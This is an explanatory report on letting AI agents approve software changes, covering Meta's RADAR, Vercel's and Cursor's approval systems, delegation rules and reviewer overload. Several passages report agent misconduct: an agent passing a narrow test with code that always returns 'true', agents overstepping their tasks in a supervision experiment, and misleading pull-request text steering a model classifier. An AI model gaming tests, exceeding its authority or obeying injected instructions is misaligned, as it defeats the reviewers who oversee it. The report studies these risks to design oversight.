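False alarms matter too, because each one sends a sound change back to a human reviewer. In Sion and April's study, the checker's unfiltered tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Many of these blocks came from a fault in the researchers' test software, but 8 remained after they fixed it.

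The ratio holds only for the pair of models that the shop measured. Ghanem, who has not yet measured it himself, advises measuring it again whenever either model changes and keeping the probe set secret so that nobody can prepare for it.

### What different models, deterministic tests and proofs add

Using a different model as the checker may add knowledge that the writing agent lacks. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original one. The original model in a new session scored highest on the ten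 programs in the set, which also included tutorials and scripts for talks.

Review by a different model can also make programs worse. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs and could rewrite them, the share of correct programs fell from 91.4 to 82.8 percent. Claude's reviews raised the share for GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. In Sion and April's study, a checker from another provider found no more faults than the writing agent's own tests, though they compared only one pair of models.

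A checker from another supplier may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The study's questions were not coding tasks, but the result is consistent with the shared failures found in separately written programs. The shop should choose a strong checker first, prefer a different model from the writer's if two are equally good, and measure how well the two work together.

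Ghanem prefers deterministic tests and code analysers to a second model for any fault they can detect. These tools always give the same result for the same code. But an analyser that finds memory errors won't detect that a customer can read someone else's orders unless somebody has written a check for that.

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human changes to open-source projects with model-written code and inspected 212 cases by hand. Code could pass a project's whole test suite and still be wrong, because the relevant tests didn't exist. Asking a model to write the missing tests solves only part of the problem. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites for model-written code detected at most about 30 percent of a set of difficult faults, even after correction and with inputs that triggered the faults.

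Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches errors by making small deliberate errors in the code and counting how many the tests detect. Sion and April suggest requiring more of this evidence as the risk rises. The tests might have to catch every deliberate error in code that checks access rights, while a few examples would be enough for a tool that formats text.

A formal proof provides the strongest evidence because it establishes mathematically that code meets a stated property in every case, not only in the cases someone tested. The shop might prove that no request can reach an order without passing the check on who owns it. The proof would still depend on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, and it couldn't show whether two members of a household should be able to see each other's orders. Proofs also require specialist work, so they suit a small, stable piece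 of login code better than pages that change every week.

### A model delegation rule

Companies such as Meta and Vercel already let agents approve changes under company rules. The invented rule below covers changes to how the shop's pages look. It is one of several rules that together cover the shop's 180 weekly changes.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Pull requests from staff requests that change only colours, spacing or wording on ordinary pages |
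| Exclusions | Login, account and checkout pages and any file they load; scripts; prices; legal text; specifications, acceptance tests, pipeline settings and this rule |
| Required checks | All existing tests pass; a program confirms that no excluded file has changed, measures contrast and compares screenshots; a checking agent reviews the change in a new session |
| Doubtful cases | A person decides if any check fails or the checking agent is unsure |
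| Daily limit | 12 approvals; after three on the same page, a person reviews the combined result |
| Release | Canary release to 2 percent of users, with automatic rollback |
| Audit | A person examines a random 10 percent each week |
| Risk owner | The head of product, or her named deputy |
| Expiry | 90 days after she signs it |
| Withdrawal | Two flaws in the audit sample; any approval outside the scope; a serious customer complaint; a new model in either agent; the risk owner's departure |

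An ordinary program enforces the exclusions, because a misleading comment in a pull request could cause a language model to misclassify a login file as page design. Shared files are excluded because even a short change to one can have serious effects, which is also why line counts are a misleading measure of risk. For example, changing a colour setting that ordinary pages share with the checkout could make the "pay" button invisible.

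The audit threshold is a compromise between catching a rule that lets through too many flaws and keeping one that works as expected. If the agent uses its full daily limit, the audit covers about 77 changes in 90 days. If 3 percent of changes carry an escaped flaw, the chance of finding at least two is about 67 percent, assuming the auditor recognises every flaw. At 1 percent, the chance is about 18 percent, so the shop would sometimes withdraw a rule that was working as expected. For page colours, this would only mean some extra reviews while the head of product investigates.

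### Who may widen the rule

Only the head of product may widen this rule, and only within her own area of risk. Adding the checkout page would also need written consent from the head of Payments, and adding account pages would need it from the head of security. Ghanem wants a record of who widened the rule each time. That record should include the audit results, the latest miss rates and the reason for the change. An agent may compile this evidence and propose a wider rule, but neither an agent nor the developers whose changes are waiting may adopt it.

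The shop can also widen the rule without editing it. If a developer moves part of the checkout into a folder for ordinary pages, the agent gains authority over that code. Loosening the contrast test or replacing the checking agent's model has a similar effect. The head of product should have to approve these changes as she would a new version of the rule. She also shouldn't renew an expiring rule by default, since the audit may have examined too few changes to show whether the rule is safe.

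## What happened where agents approve changes

Several companies have published results from letting agents approve software changes. Meta and Vercel give the most detail, and both report that the changes their systems approved caused fewer problems than other changes. These figures are encouraging, but they mostly measure how well each company picked out its safe changes.

### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

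At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, and the company attributes more than 80 percent of that rise to agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the system Meta built to take routine changes out of the review queue.

RADAR begins by identifying who or what wrote the change, since that determines which checks follow.

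| Author of the change | Condition for entry | Changes the risk score lets through | Does a language model review each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere | People have approved the program | All | No |
| A program that uses a language model to make its edits | People have approved its configuration | Usually the safest 20 percent | Yes |
| An agent following a runbook, a prepared prompt for one kind of task | A clean record over 60 days | The safest 20 percent, or 50 percent for runbooks with a strong record | Yes |
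| A person | An eligible job and a place on an on-call rota | By default, the safest 5 percent | Yes |

A runbook has a clean record if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have reverted or rejected few of them. It also needs a minimum number of merged changes, because a short record is weak evidence. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other proceed.

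RADAR always excludes open-source code, code that affects financial reporting, and code that needs additional reviews. Meta also keeps a list of banned runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas. It excludes any runbook with "test" in its name, so that no agent can change the testing system without human oversight. A daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes, depending on the runbook, prevents one faulty prompt from adding too many changes to the shared code.

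The risk score comes from a model that learned from past changes which ones tend to cause incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, a 2024 paper from Meta on an earlier version, points out that holding back a random 10 percent of changes would catch about 10 percent of severe faults, so a useful score has to catch far more. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents.

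A language model then reads the change and sorts the edits in it into safe kinds, such as formatting or removing unused code, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It approves the change only if it classes every edit as safe and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. That rating is the model's estimate, not a measured success rate. Conventional automatic checks, including tests, must also give an acceptable result.

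An approved change from an agent waits for a set time, during which a person can reject it, and then merges. A human author whose change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter set of checks, it needs no human review.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One organisation effectively bypasses the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model's review.

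### Meta's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its revert rate was one third of the rate for other changes, and its rate of production incidents was one fiftieth. Adams and colleagues publish only these ratios, so nobody outside Meta can tell how many incidents there were. Experts at Meta examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though they were judging in hindsight.

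Both rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge. People presumably reviewed some of those. Others may never have merged, in which case they could not have caused an incident or needed a revert. The published rates therefore don't give separate figures for the changes that merged without human review.

Meta also tried loosening the risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Afterwards RADAR approved about 60 percent of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety. But they report safety ratios only for all 535,290 changes combined, not separately for before and after the threshold moved. The changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the looser threshold added, could therefore have a worse safety record than the average without noticeably affecting the combined ratios.

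Adams and colleagues write that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change "by over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. The reduction was about 70 percent if they mean that changes reviewed by people took 3.3 times as long, or about 77 percent if they mean 330 percent longer (4.3 times as long). They also report that the median time spent in review was 35 percent lower.

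### Why the comparison cannot show that RADAR reviews better

RADAR handles changes that Meta already expects to be safe. Its incident rate would therefore be lower than the rate for other changes even if its review added nothing.

Meta's own example of the risk score shows how large this effect can be. If the riskiest 10 percent of changes cause 60 percent of incidents, the other 90 percent cause 40 percent:

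incident rate of the riskiest changes = 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 times the average

incident rate of the rest = 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 times the average

The safest 90 percent have an incident rate 13.5 times lower, although nobody reviewed them any differently. RADAR usually accepts a much narrower group than this and also excludes sensitive code, so a fiftyfold gap could come entirely from which changes it accepts.

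The comparison group also changes as RADAR expands. RADAR handles more of the safe changes, which leaves human reviewers with a riskier mix, so the incident rate for the changes they review rises even if they work as carefully as before.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that their estimates are not causal. They add that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, that some reverts are only precautions, and that it is hard to tell which change caused a fault when several merge close together. Meta also has extensive automatic testing and gradual releases, which a small company may not have.

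The results show that Meta can identify hundreds of thousands of changes that rarely cause incidents and merge them without a noticeable rise in problems. It is still unknown whether the same changes would have done better or worse with a human reviewer.

### Evidence from another Meta system

A later paper, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about the language model's part in RADAR. Maddila and colleagues tested the AI reviewer that Meta currently uses, which is also part of RADAR's review step, on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. It recognised that the change needed a comment in only 24 percent of them, compared with 58 percent for a new tool they built. Security accounted for 2 percent of the existing reviewer's comments, compared with 19 percent of comments by people.

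RADAR's other checks might have sent many of those 208 changes to a person instead of letting them reach automatic approval. Still, a reviewer that misses three quarters of known problems is unlikely to explain RADAR's good record by itself. The exclusions and the risk score probably account for much of it.

Maddila and colleagues also describe a trial in which authors approved their own code changes. An AI tool showed them how far the code had drifted from what they had asked for and which lines deserved attention. Once an author confirmed that a change was correct, it could merge without a colleague reviewing it first. Meta attributed no defects to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of standard changes.

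The trial's changes had no recorded defects but were reverted twice as often as other changes, which shows how much the choice of measure matters. Only 78 authors a week were completing this process by late spring, so the difference may rest on a few reverts.

### Vercel's three phases

Vercel tested automatic approval in a repository that contains its website, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboard, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. A language model labels each request as high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, security, infrastructure and data integrity count as high risk, while styling, documentation and tests count as low. The model must quote lines from the change and explain them before it gives the label. Whatever the label, a person must review any request that changes 100 or more files or touches a path with designated owners.

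In the first phase, the model labelled every request, but the labels had no effect. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the instructions until it judged the labels accurate enough. In the second phase, the agent posted its reasons on each request, and engineers could click a link to report a wrong label. The agent began to approve low-risk requests only in the third phase. Engineers could still ask for a human review of any change, but they no longer had to wait for one if the change was labelled low-risk.

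Vercel decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate exceeded 5.1 percent (three times the usual 1.7 percent), if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system.

Setting such limits beforehand is good practice, but the limit on reverts was loose. The usual rate covers all kinds of changes, and low-risk ones go wrong much less often. Under a limit of 5.1 percent, 34 of the 671 changes that skipped review could have been reverted, when only two or three would have been expected at the rate for reviewed low-risk changes. Vercel did use a stricter standard of 1 percent when it judged the final result. The shop should set its own limit from the past record of the class of changes it wants to delegate.

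### What zero reverts in 671 changes can rule out

Engineers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed (0.39 percent).

If each change has the same probability p of a revert, and one revert doesn't make another more likely, the chance of seeing none in 671 is:

(1 − p)^671

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.45 percent. We can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a revert rate above roughly 1 in 220. Dividing 3 by the number of changes gives a quick approximation of this limit. Vercel uses a slightly more cautious method and puts the limit at 0.6 percent.

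The result doesn't show that skipping review was better, or even equally good. If the true revert rate was 0.39 percent with or without review, there was still a 7 percent chance of no reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes. If the two reverts had fallen at random among all 1,184 low-risk changes, both would have landed in the reviewed group 19 percent of the time. A small disadvantage could also have gone unnoticed. If skipping review had doubled the revert rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, there would still have been a 26 percent chance of no reverts in 671 changes.

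The shop wants an agent to approve 180 changes a week. At a revert rate of 0.45 percent, that would mean about 40 reverts in 50 weeks, which is tolerable for changes to page colours but would be alarming for changes to refunds.

### How changes came to skip review

Vercel calls the reviewed changes its control group, but they were not a random sample. Engineers asked for reviews of 43 percent of the low-risk changes, although they didn't need them. Engineers are presumably more likely to ask for a review when they feel uneasy about a change, so the reviewed group may have contained the harder cases. The two reverts among reviewed changes, compared with none among unreviewed ones, could mean that engineers know which of their changes are risky.

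The difference may also have had little to do with risk. Vercel notes that some teams like reviews because they learn from each other's work, and 70 percent of the voluntary reviews produced no comments. Nobody can correct the comparison for engineers' choices without knowing why they asked for reviews.

A low revert count can also reflect less attention to changes rather than fewer faults. A reviewer who has read a change may later recognise it as the cause of a fault. If nobody has read it, the fault may stay in the software longer, or an engineer may repair it with a new change instead of a revert.

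### The 8 percent of security changes that the classifier did not flag

Vercel's classifier labelled 92 percent of security changes and 93 percent of data-integrity changes as high risk, a label that guarantees human review. The company cites these figures as a sign of caution, but the other 8 percent of security changes were not guaranteed a review.

Suppose that 15 of the shop's 300 weekly pull requests affect security (an invented figure). With the same miss rate, the approving agent would classify 1.2 of them a week as low-risk, or 60 in 50 weeks. Vercel's rule about paths with designated owners would catch some of these if someone had listed the right paths. Its 100-file rule would not catch the shop's login change, which touches only a few lines.

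The risky changes that the model misses may also be the hardest to recognise. Vercel tells its model to choose "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. When a short edit is dangerous because of how another part of the program uses it, the model has little evidence to find. The 671 changes without a revert offer limited reassurance, because most of them probably had nothing to do with security, and nobody has a reason to revert a change over a hole that no attacker has found yet.

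Someone might also deceive the classifier. Vercel strips invisible characters from the text the classifier reads, refuses automatic approval to first-time contributors and gives the model no tools. Vercel says a successful attack could at worst get one low-risk change approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would want to make a high-risk change look low-risk. An ordinary program that blocks listed files, as in the shop's delegation rule, doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

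### Human review at Vercel

Vercel's best argument for replacing reviews with the agent is that compulsory review "was already theater". Before the trial, people approved more than half of all requests without a comment and 18 percent within five minutes.

This conclusion goes too far, because a reviewer who reads a change and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment, and five minutes may be plenty to review a new page colour. To support it, Vercel would have needed to know how many faults were missed by reviewers who left no comment. Its figures do show that an approval alone is weak evidence that anyone looked closely.

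One rollback during the trial followed an incident caused by a change to the code that redirects visitors from one address to another. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, as designed, but the person who then reviewed it missed the fault and approved it. A single case can't establish how often people miss such faults. It also doesn't show that the agent would have caught this one, because recognising a risky type of change is easier than finding the mistake in it.

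Reviewers had more time for risky changes once they had fewer routine ones. Their load fell from 13 requests a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent, perhaps partly because the agent warned reviewers what to look for. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with hardly any scrutiny remained at about 12 percent.

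Engineers also merged more changes at weekends, and the busiest period for merging moved from the afternoon to between 6 and 10 in the evening. If merging also deploys the code, faults will appear when fewer colleagues are at work to notice them. The shop could let its agent approve changes at any hour but deploy them only during working hours.

### Reports from smaller trials

Three other companies report similar results. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19 percent of changes are approved without a human reviewer. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports that an AI system approves more than 60 percent of pull requests at Customer.io, which makes customer messaging software. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, reports a share of about 40 percent at the backup company Rewind after one week of observation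 and one week of live use.

All three report that nothing went wrong. The table gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence, and how many failures that rate would produce in the shop's 9,000 delegated changes over 50 weeks. Rewind is not in the table because North doesn't give the number of changes.

| Trial | Result | Highest rate it leaves open | Equivalent at the shop |
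|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | No reverts in 671 changes | 0.45% | 40 |
| Bates, Customer.io | No production incidents in about 500 changes | 0.6% | 54 |
| Intercom, pilot | No reverts in about 100 changes | 3% | 266 |

Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes to its server code, against 5.39 percent of human-written ones. These rates compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. Agents are involved in more than 93 percent of the company's changes, so the few that people write by hand may be unusually difficult.

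Evidence from outside the company makes a tenfold advantage look doubtful. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and compared five coding agents with people in the same repositories. Engineers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. Revert rates for the other three agents didn't differ measurably from the human rate.

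Intercom's post points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage. But if people had to approve every change, this would be true however well they reviewed them.

North gives the most detail on safeguards. More than a dozen specialised AI reviewers look for problems, but an ordinary program, whose rules people can read and test, decides whether their findings allow approval. A person must merge every change that an agent wrote. Before the launch, the company listed 13 ways the system could fail and accepted the most serious remaining risks in writing. Human reviewers agreed with the system's approvals about 99 percent of the time, but some may have seen its verdict before they decided, because the system posted it on the request.

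### Cursor's approval product

A company can buy an approval agent instead of building one. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that assigns reviewers and can approve pull requests up to a risk level the customer chooses. Cursor states that the agent doesn't replace a full code review.

The template in Cursor's *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers* has five risk levels. The agent approves very low-risk changes, such as spelling corrections, and usually approves low-risk ones, such as a small change behind a feature flag. It sends changes at the three higher levels to people. The agent must ignore instructions hidden in the pull request, judge the code itself instead of the author's description, and withdraw its approval if later edits increase the risk.

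The template would probably sort the shop's three changes the same way the shop's own rules do. It is less suitable for internal tools because it generally treats them as low risk, while the shop's support staff might issue refunds through the internal dashboard.

The customer writes further rules in policy files stored with the code. If a pull request edits one of these files, the agent applies the old version to that request, so a developer can't loosen a rule and benefit from it in the same change. If the agent can't find the old version, it requires human review.

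Several settings need attention before an organisation relies on the product:

- On Cursor's Team plan, every team member can edit the approving agent. On the Enterprise plan, only administrators can.
- A policy file overrides the general risk limit for the code it covers. Whoever may approve edits to that file can therefore widen the agent's authority.
- The agent can wait about eight minutes for Cursor's separate bug and security reviewers, and it withholds approval if they haven't finished. But if a reviewer skipped the latest edits or never started on them, the agent decides without its findings.
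- By default, the agent's status check shows success even when the agent has declined to approve. Someone who glances at a green mark could misread it.

The shop would need the Enterprise plan or an equivalent restriction to ensure that only the head of product can widen her rule. Cursor's documentation describes how the product works but contains no figures on the faults it lets through. The closest published evidence is Framer's one-month trial of an agent built with Cursor.

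### Teams that have dropped human code review

Some teams no longer require anyone to read the code, even when the change is risky. One argument for this is that a reviewer spends only a few minutes reading a change and predicting what it will do, while a machine can run the whole product thousands of times and observe what it does. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) adds that requiring people to read every line limits the agents' output to what those people can read. On this view, people should decide what the software must do and check the results, and leave the code to machines.

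StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' systems, has gone furthest in letting agents approve changes. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the company's co-founder sets the rules that people on one team must neither write code nor review it. The team found early on that ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true".

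Its replacement for review is a set of scenarios, descriptions of what a user does from start to finish. The team often keeps these outside the shared code, so that agents can't rewrite them to fit the program. It also built working imitations of services that its software connects to, such as Slack and Google Drive, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. A language model judges the outcomes, and the team calculates what it calls satisfaction:

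satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all observed runs

Satisfaction measures behaviour that a code reviewer could easily miss, but as an average it can hide a serious fault. If 980 of 1,000 runs at the shop went well, satisfaction would be 98 percent, but in the other 20 the customer might have paid late and received neither goods nor a refund. The shop would have to require every payment scenario to succeed, whatever the average.

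The score also depends on who wrote the scenarios and how good the judging model is. Hidden scenarios provide some independent evidence, as long as people decide what goes into them. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person wrote the tests or built the imitation services, which makes it hard to trace a fault to someone responsible. But McCarthy's post shows a tool for selecting and shaping scenarios, so people may have more influence than the objection suggests.

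Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, saw a demonstration of the team's work before the team published its account. So the team had something to show, but how often the software fails in use can't be judged from a demonstration. McCarthy gives no figures for faults, incidents or security holes.

OpenAI's example is less strict. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), written by an engineer at the company, describes a product whose code comes entirely from OpenAI's Codex agent. In five months, a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests and accumulated around a million lines of code. People may review a change but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews, and revises the change until they all approve it.

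Other safeguards replace part of a reviewer's work. Automatic checks ensure that each part of the program depends only on the parts it is allowed to. For each change, an agent can start a separate copy of the product, operate it through a browser and read its logs. The engineers still set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results.

The team's speed also created cleanup work, because agents copied poor patterns already in the code. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday removing them. Background agents now search for such patterns and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

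Lopopolo argues that, with so much output, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." That is plausible for a trial product with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and a few testers outside. It doesn't apply to the shop's login code, where fixing a fault can't recover stolen data. He reports no revert or fault rates. He also warns against assuming that the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment, and says nobody yet knows how coherent such a program will remain over several years.

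### Who has an interest in these results

Vercel sells an agent and the service it uses to run its classifier. Cursor sells the approval product, and OpenAI sells Codex. StrongDM's team promotes its methods and tools to other companies. Meta's researchers evaluated systems that they or their colleagues had built. Intercom, Customer.io and Rewind don't mainly sell code review, but a post about fast and safe engineering helps them attract customers and staff.

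Several of the companies published details that weaken their own case, such as Vercel's voluntary reviews and Meta's higher revert rate for self-approved changes, which is some reason to trust their figures. A bigger concern is that failed trials may go unpublished. A company whose agent let through a serious fault in its first month has little reason to write about it, so readers can't tell from a collection of successful trials how many others failed.

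### A trial that would settle the question

A randomised trial would show how agent approval alone compares with added human review, which these reports can't show. The company would first apply its delegation rule, so that only changes the agent approves enter the trial. A program would then randomly assign each change either to merge on that approval alone or to go to a human reviewer as well. Random assignment should make the changes in the two groups equally risky.

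Engineers might still ask for a review of some changes assigned to skip it. The researchers should keep these changes in the group they were assigned to, since removing them would bring back the problem in Vercel's comparison. After 90 days, people who don't know which changes had a human reviewer should count the faults, including those that engineers repaired without a revert. They should also examine a random sample of changes from both groups, because some faults will not have caused trouble yet.

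Such a trial would need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the revert rate had doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. At 180 changes a week, the shop would take more than a year to fill both groups. Meta's system has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day and approves about 60 percent of those that are eligible, so Meta could probably enrol enough in a day or two. Serious incidents are rarer than reverts, so a trial that measured them would have to be larger.

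Nobody should randomly assign login changes to skip human review. Instead, the agent and a person could each review the same change without seeing the other's verdict, with only the person's decision counting. Including changes with known faults would show which reviewer misses more faults and whether both miss the same ones.

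## Final approval by a person

The shop's delegation rules would let an agent approve 180 pull requests a week and leave 120 to people. Those 120 include the login change, the "expired" status and the code that handles card payments. A person's approval of these changes adds little unless that person was free to refuse and knew enough to do so.

### What an approval should establish

Before saying yes to a change, the approver should be satisfied that:

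- the change does what the specification asks for and nothing more;
- the code works as intended where a mistake would do the most harm, which means following that part step by step;
- the tests would fail if the code were wrong;
- the risk owners have accepted this version, and somebody can watch the deployment and reverse it.

For the third point, GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* suggests asking for a new test that fails on the old code. If the agent can't write one, either its fix is incomplete or it has misunderstood the bug.

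The repository records an approval the same way whether the approver studied the change or just clicked the button. To find out which happened, a team lead can ask the approver what she checked and what would have made her refuse. For the login change, she might answer that she traced how the code handles a wrong password, and would have refused if it let a stranger guess without limit. Someone who only glanced at the test results couldn't answer like that. The shop could require a one-sentence answer with every approval, but a reviewer in a hurry might have an agent write it, so the lead should sometimes ask in person.

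### Whether the hours are there

Suppose a proper review takes 30 minutes on average, and each of the twelve reviewers has five hours a week for reviews. These figures and the shop's others in this section are invented.

hours needed = 300 changes × 0.5 = 150

hours available = 12 reviewers × 5 = 60

If people reviewed all 300 changes in the 60 hours they have, each review could take 12 minutes. If the agent approves 60 percent, the reviewers have exactly enough time to give each of the remaining 120 changes the half hour it needs.

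In practice they would still fall short, because the agent takes the easy changes. If the 180 delegated changes would have needed only 15 minutes each, those changes account for 45 of the 150 hours. The other 120 then need 105 hours, or 52.5 minutes each. Auditing a sample of the agent's approvals also takes time.

The shop could give each reviewer 8.75 hours a week instead of five. That would not be unusual, since the median respondent in a survey of 2,590 developers, described below, reported six to ten hours. Or it could keep the 60 hours and limit its agents to opening 68 of these demanding changes a week. It shouldn't delegate more changes just to make the hours fit, because a change to the refund code carries the same risk however busy the reviewers are.

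Shorter reviews are another option. GitHub's guide describes a ten-minute routine, which would take 50 hours for all 300 changes. The reviewer scans the list of files, checks whether the change weakens any tests, looks for duplicated functions, follows one critical path from start to finish, checks security, and asks for evidence. The routine allows about three minutes for the critical path, which may be enough for a small repair but not for working out what happens to a payment that arrives after an order has expired.

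### What happens to review when changes multiply

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests on average.

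| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 to 31 percent. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention to give.

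Reverts did not become more common. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert and that reverts are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. The lost reviews may have been catching very little, or faults may be building up unnoticed, and the study can't establish which. In either case, the shop would be unwise to count a silent approval from an overloaded reviewer as a safeguard.

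*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and a survey of 2,590. One interviewee said of people who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 35 percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Forty-seven percent said this had become more frequent since AI-assisted coding began, and 19 percent said it had become less frequent.

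AI review didn't clearly relieve the pressure on reviewers. Most respondents who used AI for review thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. These are all self-reports, and only 9 percent of invited developers took part.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern among their most prolific contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The median gap between these and AI-assisted requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was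 already about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so the agents don't account for all of the difference between these contributors and others.

### Automation bias

People also tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier experiments and describes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Both experts and beginners made these errors, particularly when they had several tasks at once, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them.

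People who use coding agents now face a similar test many times a day, when an agent asks permission to run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Most still paid more attention when an agent asked to write or delete something.

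Approving a pull request is different because it happens less often and involves much more reading. But the habit may carry over if the shop sends each reviewer many changes that are nearly always fine.

Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Policies that participants wrote in advance blocked even less of this overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. This is a reason for caution about delegation rules as well as human approval. However, participants had left most of their rules set to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them while the agent was running. The shop's rule for page colours works differently, because an ordinary program enforces its exclusions.

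The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers are more lenient with agents' pull requests. Gao and colleagues, cited by Salerno's team, found that requests written with AI merged faster and received fewer comments than those written by people alone. A study by He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, and found the opposite. Requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge. The second comparison is more careful, but it comes from a single company that applied the labels itself.

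An eye-tracking study cited by Salerno and colleagues found that developers looked longer at code labelled as a language model's work but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The developers also acted differently from how they said they intended to, which is a reason for caution about every survey in this section.

### Sending reviewers to the riskiest changes

Meta ran a randomised trial to test whether extra human attention helps with the changes most likely to cause trouble. The trial, reported by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, covered the riskiest 5 percent of changes, as ranked by Meta's risk score. Over five weeks, 7,981 changes went through normal review and 7,813 received extra scrutiny.

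For the second group, the system added a recommended reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to merge without resolving the risk. The author could resolve it by getting approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a way to switch the change off safely. The author could also bypass the warning by giving a reason.

Compared with normal review, 9.56 percent more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. Authors abandoned 13 percent more changes, and reviewers wrote 6 percent more comments. The time from publishing a change to merging it increased by only 0.45 percent.

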